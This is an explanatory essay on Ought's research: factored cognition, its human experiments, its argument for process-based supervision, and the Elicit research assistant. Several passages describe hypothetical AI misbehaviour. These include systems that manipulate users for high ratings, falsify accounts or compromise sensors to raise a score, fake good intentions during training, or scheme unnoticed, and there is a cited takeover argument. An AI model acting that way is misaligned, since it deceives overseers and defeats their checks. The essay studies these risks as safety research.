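# Ought's theory of change: AI research assistants as safety work

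## Factored cognition and Ought's experiments with people, 2017–2020

Ought was a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that looked for ways to use machine learning to support human reasoning. Its theory of change was that advanced AI becomes less risky if machine learning gets good early at helping people think, using methods people can inspect. The lab later pursued this through Elicit, an AI research assistant. In an online question-and-answer session, *AMA*, Ought's staff described Elicit's design as an implementation of "factored cognition". Ought started with that idea and spent much of its early life testing it on people.

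Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought in 2017. In May 2018 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 for general support. Together with a second donation, this was enough to hire up to three people. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, Ought's mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". The wording changed little over the next five years, and Ought (2023) still wrote of helping humans arrive at good answers.

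The case for the grant relied heavily on Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who had worked out much of the theory that Ought wanted to test. He also advised Open Philanthropy, the second donor, on technical matters and sat on Ought's board. Open Philanthropy cited his enthusiasm as a reason for funding the lab, along with its own view that the research was important and neglected. In 2019 it granted Ought another $1,000,000 over two years, and in 2020 another $1,593,333.

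### Why split up a thought?

Training a machine-learning system requires a person or program that can tell good output from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by where that judgment can come from. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can check the label on a photograph. But no single person can judge a transit design or an economic policy well, and waiting ten years to see how the transit system turned out is too slow to learn from. Developers then tend to train on a stand-in they can measure, such as user satisfaction, and a system that optimizes the stand-in strongly enough may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings. This problem is part of what researchers call alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, including when people cannot easily check the work.

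Factored cognition is a possible solution. It means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into small sub-tasks, each of which can be done without knowing the whole. The splitting is called decomposition. Someone working on a piece of a physics problem need not even know that the problem is about physics, whereas everyone in a car factory knows that the product is a car. If people can break hard questions down this far, each piece is small enough for an ordinary person to do or check, and the pieces together might answer a question that no one person could have answered or checked.

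Stuhlmüller described a working version in talks in the spring of 2018. A participant opens a workspace that contains one question. They can answer it, take notes, or ask sub-questions, each of which goes to a different participant with a fresh workspace and perhaps fifteen minutes to work. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, though these may contain links to longer material, so a question about a novel need not include the novel. Stuhlmüller pointed out that people following such rules can in principle carry out any computer program, so if the method fails on a problem, it must be because people working in short stretches could not come up with the right procedure. He expected trouble with tasks that rely on accumulated intuition, such as solving an exercise halfway through a maths textbook. A student has built up intuitions over hundreds of pages by then, and it was not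 clear to him how a crowd of fifteen-minute workers could replace those. Looking back on the talks, he added that factored cognition is a research question and not an alignment method by itself, since even a favourable answer would not settle how to train an AI system with it.

Christiano had named the idealised form of this process HCH in 2016, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a tree of people, or of models imitating them, who each have little time and answer a question by delegating sub-questions to copies of themselves. The researcher Beth Barnes gave the example of planning a holiday on the podcast AXRP (2021). One copy of you looks up flight prices, another looks up climates, a third checks the travel restrictions, and you put their answers together. Any copy with too much to do can call on copies of its own.

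Amplification is Christiano's method for training a model to approximate an infinite tree of people, which nobody could hire. A person, H, receives a question and thinks of a few sub-questions. The model, X, answers those, and H composes a final answer from the replies. X then learns to predict the answers that H and X produce together. At first X answers at random, so H works without useful help and X learns only the easy answers. Once X can handle easy questions, H can use it for slightly harder ones, and X learns those too. The pair always stays a little ahead of X alone, and X keeps training on the pair's answers. If all goes well, n rounds with two sub-questions per step approximate a tree of roughly 2ⁿ people. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues stressed that X can still learn if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy alone.

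Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The model learned to solve them almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. But a hand-written program split the problems in every case. The whole scheme depends on humans being able to decompose interesting real-world tasks, and Christiano and colleagues conceded that their results give no evidence about whether humans can.

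Language models in 2018 were too weak to settle whether factored cognition would work, so Ought had people play the part of the models. The 2019 paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which calls for more experiments of this kind, lists Ought's project among earlier work that combined AI safety and social science.

### The relay, September to November 2018

Ought's first sizeable test was a relay, led by Ben Goldhaber and based on an idea from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification paper. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both some insight and working code. One of the easier puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared notes document and a code editor, then a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over both.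 The chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

A total of 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work and solved four.

The players spent little time on each problem, which may partly explain this poor result. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems comes to 72 minutes each, or about seven turns, and the organisers estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem. Many chains stopped early, and only 25 of the 40 had more than five players. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than one person at Project Euler problems. They hedged because they had not run a proper comparison with people working alone. Practised players might also have found better ways to divide the work.

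On a puzzle called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the answer in three separate attempts. On another, A Scoop of Blancmange, the final answer was off by one part in a hundred million. The longest chain, with 41 players working on Pandigital Step Numbers, made real progress but failed, probably because one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly. The bug was still there at the last player's turn. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too little time for that.

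One participant later described being handed a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the entire turn reading it. The same person did well when an earlier player had left a task that made sense alone, such as "write a fast test for prime numbers". This fits the theory, since the turns that worked were the ones with a self-contained sub-task. It also suggests that the hard part is creating such a task, because somebody first has to understand the problem well enough to define one, all within ten minutes.

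The relay was an imperfect test of factored cognition because its participants worked in sequence and passed on one growing set of notes, while HCH is a tree in which each person sees only their own question. Goldhaber said afterwards that little could be concluded about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software could each explain the failures.

### Judging arguments one step at a time, January 2020

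In 2019 Ought switched from asking a crowd to produce answers to testing whether a crowd could evaluate an expert's answers. It reasoned that training a machine-learning system produces, at best, an expert that will do whatever earns a good score, so people need a way of scoring that rewards experts for revealing what they know. In one version of the experiment, an honest expert and a malicious one both read a whole album review, and a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between them. The judge could ask up to six questions, and new judges evaluated the experts' answers to those in the same way. By October 2019 more than 60 participants were putting over 150 hours a week into such experiments.

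Ought's most detailed write-up of its results, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published by William Saunders and colleagues at Ought in January 2020, used a simpler design. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, by building a "claim tree". At depth 0, the tree is just the claim. At depth 1, it has supporting quotes from the review. At depth 2, it has subclaims supporting the claim and quotes supporting each subclaim. A different expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine the argument.

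The judges had not read the review, and each saw one step. They either saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, or saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was. At least four people judged every step. To turn their estimates into a verdict, the researchers picked a percentile and a threshold. A step failed if the estimate at that percentile was below the threshold, and the claim failed if any step did. For example, if four judges said 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%, and the step would fail at a threshold of 50%.

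One tree, in the simplified form that the researchers gave, shows how this goes. The main claim was that the reviewer is glad the film's political statement was distributed globally despite a ban in China. It had four subclaims:

- the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history
- the reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism
- the reviewer describes its politically charged reception
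- the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban

That gave the judges five steps to check: each of the four subclaims against its quotes, and the main claim against the four subclaims. The main claim was false, but the subclaims looked like ample support and the judges accepted the argument. The reviewer was excited to see the film's artistic take on history spreading. The argument had no subclaim that the *political statement* caused the pleasure, and the judges overlooked the gap. The opposing expert could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotes from the review as rebuttals and no quote can show that something is missing from the argument.

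Another false claim, that a film features a group of high-school activists, exposed a different weakness. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. This is clear from the full review, which mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate. But the evidence is spread across perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and a rebuttal was limited to about 200.

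The researchers measured the method's precision (the share of accepted claims that were true), recall (the share of true claims that the method accepted), and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right).

| Depth of tree | Percentile and threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim alone) | 72nd, 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 (claim and quotes) | 30th, 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
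| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotes) | 1st, 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. The dataset had 51 trees, of which 49 had enough judgements at every step. Accuracy increases with depth, as factored cognition requires.

The problem with the second column is that the researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. Fitting the settings this way makes any method look better. The depth-0 row gives an idea of how much, because those judges had nothing to go on. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between true and false, they got 20 of 51 right. The fitted settings still gave them an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim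 unread.

The results depend on the settings. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy at depth 2 drops from 0.69 to 0.59 and precision drops to 0.60. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy is 0.55. The best setting at depth 2 uses the 1st percentile, so in effect the most doubtful judge decides each step. That makes sense because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read; their average estimates mostly exceeded 50% even for false claims. But one would want to fix this setting in advance and try it on new trees.

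Ought listed further weaknesses. Its employees wrote the claims and the trees, and were told to pick claims that suit a depth-2 tree. Although some depth-2 judges saw more text than depth-1 judges did, the data did not show a significant difference between the two depths. There is fair evidence that a few quotes help, but almost none that splitting the argument further does. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) called the method "brittle in its current form", even for arguments of one to five steps.

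### Do people factor problems badly?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that nobody had needed the experiments to learn that humans are bad at factoring problems, because anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people already knows it. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. In his view, a business owner who knows what they want and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually produce a worse contract than an owner who knows the law. For centuries, firms have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and they haven't. He didn't think good intentions would solve it either, since most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help. An alignment scheme built on decomposition would need nearly all hard problems to split well, because a single sub-problem that doesn't can make the whole attempt fail.

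An engineer in the same discussion similarly argued that ten people can design a better device than one can, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until their understandings overlap. For example, the best fix for a problem with the device's laser is sometimes a different algorithm, which someone who knows only about the laser won't see.

Wentworth labelled his post a one-sided rant, not his considered view, and some of its details don't match the record. He wrote that the relay's turns lasted five minutes, though he said he wasn't sure; they lasted ten. He remembered hearing about it as an upcoming experiment in the summer of 2019, more than half a year after the relay had ended, so he may have confused it with Ought's later work. He also passed on a participant's story that the notes were mostly useless and that one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore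 them and solve the puzzle alone. That may well have happened on some problems, but it didn't happen on Prize Strings.

The replies were about how closely HCH resembles a company. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who was himself sceptical of HCH, named two differences. Real people have different interests, and they are expensive, so institutions must economise on them. He noted that in the economic theory of the firm, most of the waste comes from conflicting interests, which copies of one cooperative worker don't have. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, added that a protocol for working together is far easier to establish when every worker is the same model, whereas each new member of a human organisation has to learn it. He suspected that the relay players would have done much better with a protocol agreed in advance. Shah also mentioned size, since a hundred rounds of amplification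 with two sub-questions each approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and said that testing them on humans should therefore be a high priority, which he credited Ought with roughly doing. The argument about size did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He told Dai that much of the trouble in organisations is about information and would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing. He had seen plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about twenty people who did. In a very large tree, some worker will also send up a message that is catchy and wrong. The workers above will pass on whatever persuades them, so the message that reaches the top will be the most persuasive out of an enormous number, even if no one meant any harm. Dai replied that this might be so, but that experience with human institutions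 could not establish it.

I think the crux, which I take from Dai and Wentworth together, is whether organisations fail mainly because their members want different things or mainly because explaining things takes so much effort. Using copies of one person would remove only the first cause. Ought's experiments somewhat support the second explanation, since the relay players all wanted to solve the puzzle but still spent their turns reading, and the clues about the "brats" were too scattered to fit into a short quote. However, the players had neither practice nor a protocol. Shah had also predicted before anyone played that ten-minute turns would go badly on hard problems, with a slowdown of more than fifty times on one of them, and he remained hopeful about decomposition. Because both hopeful and scornful observers expected the result, it does little to show which of them is right.

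An experiment with practised people, an agreed protocol and deeper trees might have done so. Ought had said it wanted to work up to trees of depth 5 and claims about whole collections of books. Wei Dai later commented on Evans's announcement of the 2020 results, asking whether they were the last, since they did not seem very conclusive and he could find nothing more recent.

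## The 2022 argument for a research assistant as safety work

Ought moved from experiments with people to building a product. In an AMA in August 2022, its staff explained that the experiments had been hard to interpret because, when one failed, they often couldn't tell whether decomposition was at fault or they had set the wrong task. By then language models could do some of the work that Ought had once given to volunteers, and Stuhlmüller regarded Elicit as a "natural continuation" of the earlier studies.

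He and his colleague Jungwon Byun published the reasoning behind Elicit in April 2022, in three posts over about a week. The argument in the first, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, goes like this:

1. In the short term, process-based systems make machine learning useful for tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time, such as long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research.
2. In the long term, they help avoid catastrophes caused by systems that game the measures of their outcomes.
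3. Both process-based and outcome-based systems tend to entrench themselves, outcome-based ones much more strongly.
4. It is still open which kind the most powerful systems will be.
5. So it is crucial to push toward process-based training now.

Ought wrote that the post contained "almost no new ideas" and mostly credited Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato, a DeepMind researcher, for any it did contain. The other two posts explained that Ought would push for its approach by building Elicit.

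A process-based system consists of steps that people can understand, and people supervise each step directly. Developers optimise an outcome-based system as a whole so that its final results score well. A system can have parts with sensible names and still be outcome-based. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without human examples, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how it will change and one that chooses moves. But its training is end-to-end, meaning that it adjusts all three networks together to win more games, so the second network need not contain anything that a person would recognise as a model of the game.

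Ought took its examples of trusting a process from outside machine learning. One was the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, without needing to watch a series of similar telescopes succeed or fail.

Later in 2022, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy used the term for the more modest aim of not accidentally rewarding an AI for directly dangerous behaviour. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* (2023) notes that Ought's version has different ingredients.

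### Iron supplements, two ways

Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. Ought sketched a process for finding out from the scientific literature:

1. Clarify the question, including the kind of iron, the hoped-for benefits and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. For each study, ask whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
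4. Throw out every study that fails any of these checks.
5. Combine the remaining studies into an answer that explains the evidence. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

Ought admitted that this is "far from a great process". But each step is a small task that one person can demonstrate and another can check. If the system wrongly counts a trial in anaemic patients as relevant to a healthy man, he can find the step where it went wrong, and the developers can train that step on better examples.

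In the outcome-based version, which Ought's *Elicit* describes and rejects, the developers start with a large collection of research questions and finished literature reviews, and train a network end to end until it turns questions into reviews that look right. The same man types in his question and gets a few confident paragraphs about iron, which may well be correct. But the training rewarded text that looks like a good review, and he can't tell from the paragraphs whether the network weighed the trials or only copied the phrasing of reviews. The developers could try to train on the real outcome instead, by waiting to see whether people who followed the advice felt better. That would take months, and they still wouldn't know how any one person would have felt without the iron.

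Ought expected most systems to end up somewhere in between. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, has recognisable steps, but it learns which searches to make from people's ratings of its final answers.

### Usefulness now, safety later

In the short term, Ought expected AI to get good at persuading people and keeping them watching before it got good at AI policy, long-term planning or alignment research, because persuasion gives faster feedback. A system that persuades people in short conversations can have thousands of them a day, and each one shows whether the persuasion worked. A system's forecast of a vaccine's effects over thirty years can't be scored until those years have passed. Ought wanted to shift the balance toward the second group of tasks, and called the resulting advantage "differential capabilities". The phrase resembles "differential technological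 development", the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces that term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Supervising the process would help because a person can judge today whether a forecaster consulted the right historical cases, even if the forecast can't be checked for decades. But this only works if long tasks can be divided into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought called this the fundamental problem to solve, and its experiments with people had not resolved it.

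A process can also look sensible at every step and still produce bad forecasts, which is hard to detect without outcomes. The telescope's engineers trusted its modules partly because they had tested them, but nobody has tested most parts of a thirty-year forecast. One reader of the post also complained that nobody had laid out the right processes for the models to follow.

In its long-term claim, Ought took up a worry that Christiano and colleagues had raised in 2018 about training on proxies such as user satisfaction. It argued that if compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to raise a system's score, a capable enough system will eventually do it. Ought compared two business advisers. The outcome-based adviser learns which decisions led to high returns, so it will also learn to falsify the accounts if that raises the measured returns. The process-based adviser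 learns to propose decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to examine them, judges good in advance.

A system could also learn to game the supervisor's approval, though, by writing steps that please supervisors. Ought's own judges in 2020 had tended to believe what they read. Ought argued that small components leave less room for this because a model with little computing power and memory is less able to hide extensive knowledge from the people checking it. Ought expected any system to keep some end-to-end training but thought that reducing the amount would still help.

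A commenter doubted that process-based systems are easier to make safe. They expected to be better at predicting the failures of a machine-learning system optimised for a particular outcome in a particular environment than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Inputs that break the machine-learning system are probably also easier to find by automated search. If so, people would do better to use their limited supervision time to specify the outcome. This is a good objection to any claim that understandable parts guarantee an understandable whole, because programmers can read every line of a large program and still miss its bugs. The objection is weaker for tasks whose outcomes nobody can specify well, such as thirty-year forecasts, and those tasks interested Ought most.

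People sometimes asked Ought whether it was working to make AI useful or to make it safe. It answered that these would become the same problem once automated systems make most of the world's decisions. For example, a government might want an AI's advice on vaccine policy for the next thirty years, when developers only know how to train advisers on ratings. The government would have to either go without a capability it needs or use advice optimised for good ratings. Better process-based systems would solve both problems. In 2022 the problems still looked separate because AI systems weren't yet good at gaming measures.

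### The pull toward end-to-end training

Ought conceded that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system's score on any single measure, and explained how such training gradually turns a process-based system into an outcome-based one. In the iron example, developers could record how users rate the final answers and adjust every step to raise the ratings. If users like clear verdicts, the step that rejects biased studies might become more lenient, because including more studies makes the verdict clearer. The ratings would rise, but the step would no longer check for bias, despite its name, and nobody could interpret it separately from the rest.

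The pull in the other direction would come from the system's own procedures. One component proposes a change and gives its reasons, and another checks the proposal for errors. For example, the first might propose adjusting some weights because this improves the overall results, and the second would reject the change because the parts would lose their clear roles. Ought admitted that this pull is weaker. It operates only within a single system, and it requires a fairly sharp line between components with clear roles and those without.

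A commenter asked why the people maintaining a system would include such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for the final result. The commenter saw more hope in cost. The developers of a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or they could join a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose action network. The second option is likely to be much cheaper if many products share the cost of training the two networks. Ought's staff similarly said in the AMA that they wanted others to copy Elicit's approach out of self-interest. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, a 2024 post from Elicit, called approaches with this kind of appeal "alignment windfalls".

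The history of machine learning was evidence against process-based systems. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems and later replaced them with end-to-end ones. Ought acknowledged that the structured systems in those fields were "much worse" and that nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. DeepMind and OpenAI also had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. Ought could say that process-based systems were ahead in 2022 only by counting all the world's software, most of which used little or no machine learning.

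It still thought the effort worthwhile, because process-based systems didn't have to win everywhere. If early advanced AI caused trouble, people would probably want to switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, and they could switch only if someone had already worked out how to build them. This makes the conclusion more plausible than premise 3 alone does, but it assumes that the trouble comes early enough and is mild enough for people to react.

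### Two criteria of success

Ought said it would succeed if two things happened. The first was that Elicit "radically increases the amount of good reasoning in the world", by extending what experts can do and making careful reasoning more accessible to everyone else. The second was that Elicit turned out to be a scalable machine-learning system built on steps people can understand, with supervision of its process. The field would then learn from Elicit about safe designs for advanced AI.

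Ought called the two criteria "fundamentally intertwined" because it was betting that process-based designs would produce the good reasoning. But a product could meet one criterion without the other. An Elicit that used one large end-to-end model could be very useful and meet only the first, while a transparent Elicit that nobody wanted would meet at most the second. Ought's staff recognised this tension and said in the AMA that the best solution to some product problems might be a bigger model.

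Neither criterion counts what a better research tool might do for people who are trying to make AI more powerful.

### Speeding up the wrong research

A reader raised this point in a comment on the April post on Ought's theory of change, asking whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. Stuhlmüller expected Elicit to (a) lead to more and better thinking about how to reduce the risk, (b) move machine learning toward designs that are easier to align, and (c) contribute something to capabilities. He argued that the worry about (c) assumes Elicit is very useful, in which case it should also be very useful for safety research, so a larger effect on capabilities implies larger effects on (a) and (b).

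A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what this leaves open. Suppose that safety researchers need 12 more years to learn how to make advanced AI safe, and that dangerous AI is 10 years away. Safety comes two years too late. If Elicit doubles the speed of both, safety takes six years and dangerous AI five, so safety is still a year late. No equal speed-up can reverse the order, because 12 divided by any number is more than 10 divided by the same number. If capabilities research goes *c* times as fast and safety research *s* times as fast, safety comes first only when

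12/*s* < 10/*c*, which means *s*/*c* > 1.2.

So if capabilities research goes 1.5 times as fast, safety research has to go more than 1.8 times as fast. Stuhlmüller gave a reason to think that *s* is large whenever *c* is, but this doesn't establish whether *s*/*c* exceeds 1.2. His effect (b) might help by reducing the amount of safety work left. If designs that are easier to align cut it from 12 years to 9, safety would come first without any speed-up. That part of the reply therefore depends on premise 3 and on whether process-based systems can compete.

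Some safety work can't go faster. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post from late 2026, mentions campaigning for a pause in AI development, and adds in the discussion that people working on legislation in Congress would gain little from earlier access to better AI. Suppose that four of the 12 years of safety work in the invented example can't be sped up. If capabilities research doubles in speed, dangerous AI arrives in five years, and safety researchers have one year left to do the other eight years of work, so they would need to do it more than eight times as fast. If capabilities research goes 2.5 times as fast, dangerous AI arrives just as the four fixed years end, and no speed-up of the remaining work is enough.

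Stuhlmüller also thought it would be surprising if Elicit helped capabilities much compared with organisations that pursue them deliberately and tools built for that purpose. A commenter on the 2026 post similarly argued that AI companies already push so hard on general capabilities that outsiders can add little, while some skills that matter for alignment, such as moral philosophy, get much less attention. This seems right, and it limits the harm, so *c* would stay close to 1 in the toy example. But *s* would still have to exceed 1.2 for Elicit to change the order.

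The little evidence about the ratio in 2022 was unfavourable. A user commenting on Ought's post about Elicit found the tool "far more useful for general ML/capabilities stuff than alignment" and had mostly stopped trying it for alignment after a few searches turned up nothing. The user suspected this was because much alignment research appears on the websites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which Elicit didn't seem to search. That is one person's experience, and adding the missing sources might have fixed the problem. Stuhlmüller promised to shift the balance by focusing on safety research and researchers, "especially conceptual research", and admitted that Ought wasn't doing this very well yet.

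Conceptual research may be the hardest kind for AI to speed up. A later forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI ...*, rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research by how much AI is likely to speed them up. The capabilities areas averaged 6.45 out of 10 and the safety areas 5.21. Alignment theory came last with 4.04. But three of the safety areas scored higher than improvements to the basic training of models, which need a great deal of computing power. The forecast took about a week, its ratings came partly from chatbots, and the forecaster warned that the results depend on uncertain weights. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* is more hopeful about safety research in general but also predicts smaller gains for conceptual work than for empirical work.

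According to the forecast, safety research lags mainly because its feedback is less clear, which is the same problem Ought had described in its short-term claim. The forecast therefore supports both Ought's view of what needs fixing and the fear that a general research tool will help capabilities more than safety until the feedback problem is fixed. The forecaster still favoured building tools specifically for safety research, despite a significant risk of also speeding up capabilities.

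### Careless users, bad intentions and good planners

The reader who asked about capabilities also worried that Elicit would make careless or less altruistic organisations, including companies and militaries, more competent. Stuhlmüller wanted careless people to use Elicit because it would help them notice more unintended consequences. "In a sense, we're all less careful actors right now," he wrote. As for people with worse motives, Ought would favour more altruistic users when deciding whom to work with and give access to, and would monitor use.

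The reader remained uneasy about the first answer because important decision-makers rarely seem to care enough about large risks, even ones that people can predict and plan for reasonably well, such as pandemics. Better reasoning helps people who have overlooked a danger more than it helps people who know about it but have other priorities. Stuhlmüller replied that Ought was reporting its current guess and would change its plans if the downsides turned out to outweigh the benefits.

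In the AMA, Yonatan Cale, a software developer, pointed out that high-quality reasoning is about as general a skill as a tool can offer, so someone could use such a tool to plan military robots. Stuhlmüller thought that tools made for such purposes would usually work better. He considered misuse a real concern but an easier problem than alignment, because Ought could monitor and restrict what people did with Elicit. Those controls work for a service that Ought runs itself, but they would not stop anyone from building a copy, which the reader in April had expected to be fairly easy.

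Ought was more candid about a smaller kind of misuse, namely looking for one-sided evidence. It hoped to help people who do this by accident, for example by showing them possible critiques of a paper. It conceded that Elicit might, for the time being, be slightly more useful than the alternatives to people who do it on purpose.

Cale's first question had been more basic. He said Ought seemed to be doing a good job of creating an AI that can plan its way through complicated, vague problems, and asked whether that wasn't "exactly what we're afraid of". Stuhlmüller answered that the danger is a system that can plan well when nobody knows how to direct its planning toward what people want. He cited an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that such systems could lead to an AI takeover. Her argument assumes that the systems are trained end to end on a signal that can't distinguish a system with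 the right intentions from one that fakes them during training. Ought meant to avoid that kind of training by combining smaller models without training them jointly.

Cale then asked whether the smaller models might be misaligned themselves. Stuhlmüller replied that a small model is less likely to be scheming unnoticed, and that a narrow task makes it easier to collect feedback and search for failures. Another answer in the thread gave the example of finding out whether a study was double-blind. Elicit might ask whether the participants knew which treatment they got, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether one particular paragraph says there was a placebo. The model given this last question returns a confidence level and the relevant phrases, so a person can check its answer in seconds.

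Cale also worried that the whole collection of models might pursue a goal very effectively and still not do what its user meant. Stuhlmüller saw little difference between advice and action once AI becomes generally capable, so he didn't claim that giving only advice made Elicit safe. He argued that people, with help from AI, could verify by reasoning that the parts add up to a correct system. Checking the answer about the placebo is easy, but checking that the system asked all the right questions is harder, and Ought's judges had overlooked a missing subclaim in 2020.

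## Elicit as a test of the argument, and its spinout from Ought, 2020–2023

Elicit began as a forecasting tool. Ought ended its experiments with people in late 2019, and by October 2020 it had built a website where forecasters could write down what they expected and why. A user forecasting SpaceX's value in 2030 could enter probabilities for several ranges, attach notes to them and see the resulting curve. The ranges could overlap, and their probabilities didn't have to add up to 100%. Elicit calculated what other probabilities these implied, so users could notice any they disagreed with and adjust their forecast.

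Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) called judgmental forecasting a "proving ground" for delegating thinking to machines. Many decisions depend on comparing two forecasts. For example, a company considering $10 million of advertising would forecast its revenue with and without the adverts. Forecasts of unusual events depend on judgement because there is too little data to train a model on. Ought planned for users to do nearly all the reasoning at first. Elicit would imitate the steps they recorded, then suggest sub-questions, and eventually propose a full breakdown of the question for the user to check.

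Ought soon added features based on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in June 2020. *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (Jungwon Byun, posting as jungofthewon, 2020) invited people to create "actions" for Elicit by giving it a few examples. Elicit could then apply an action to thousands of publications or datasets. Existing actions included finding relevant think tank reports and splitting a vague query into more concrete questions.

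These features helped with the research that comes before a forecast, which Ought came to see as the bigger problem. In the 2022 AMA, Ought explained that a lack of good research and reasoning held back many forecasts, and that better forecasting software wouldn't fix this. In 2021 it turned Elicit into a tool for reviewing academic literature.

Ought chose researchers as its first users partly because progress in many fields depends on good research, and partly because researchers care about how someone reached a conclusion. They also have explicit procedures that a developer can copy. A systematic review, for example, follows set steps for finding and combining studies so that others can reproduce it. About 30% of the researchers who signed up before the change said they most needed help with literature review, the most common answer. Ought also saw a connection to alignment, because if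 Elicit could help novices reach the judgements of experts, Ought might learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

### One question through the workflow

Suppose a researcher asks, "What is the impact of creatine on cognition?" Byun and Stuhlmüller used this example in an essay for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In early 2022 Elicit's literature review consisted of about ten sub-tasks, which included these:

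1. Elicit searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and ranked the papers by how likely they were to answer the question. The search compared meanings, so a paper about creatine and memory could rank highly without containing the word "cognition".
2. For each of the top papers, a language model read the abstract and wrote one sentence summarising its answer to the question.
3. Other models identified which papers were randomised trials or reviews. If the question had a yes-or-no answer, GPT-3 also judged which answer the abstract supported.
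4. Elicit extracted details from the abstract, such as who took part, what they took and which outcomes the study measured.
5. It searched the later papers that cited each study for criticism of the study's methods.

The researcher could open an answer to see which part of the paper it came from. They could also select the most useful papers, and Elicit would look for more among their references and the works that cited them. Byun and Stuhlmüller contrasted this with asking GPT-3 directly, which gave a coherent answer but no way to judge whether it was true. Google Scholar returned papers but left the researcher to find the answers in them.

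Running so many steps could be slow, since the largest models took more than a second per query. Ought therefore built an engine that ran as many steps as it could in parallel on many machines and displayed results as they arrived. Ought's engineers had to specify only which tasks depended on which others, for example that writing the summaries depended on the ranking. If, for example, ranking took two seconds and ten papers then needed four one-second queries each, running the steps one after another would take 42 seconds. If the 40 queries didn't depend on each other, the engine could run them all at once, and the researcher would wait three seconds. Ought thought that decomposition could compete with end-to-end training only if running a new workflow took almost no effort.

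### Popularity and accuracy in 2022

Even a step as small as summarizing an abstract in one sentence could be hard to get right. Ought first showed GPT-3 a few worked examples followed by a new abstract. The results were often irrelevant or hard to understand, and some were hallucinations, meaning the abstract didn't support them. GPT-3 had the whole abstract and could have copied out the best sentence, so Ought considered the model "capable but unaligned" in this case.

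In late 2021 Ought switched to fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of one task. This made the summaries clearer and more relevant, but at first it made hallucination worse. Better training data then reduced the problem. Ought told a reader of its April 2022 plan that misrepresentations were down to about 10%, which it called "obviously still unacceptable".

If one summary in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, a researcher who relies on ten summaries has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one is wrong. They can catch the errors by checking each summary against its abstract, but this takes some of the time Elicit saves.

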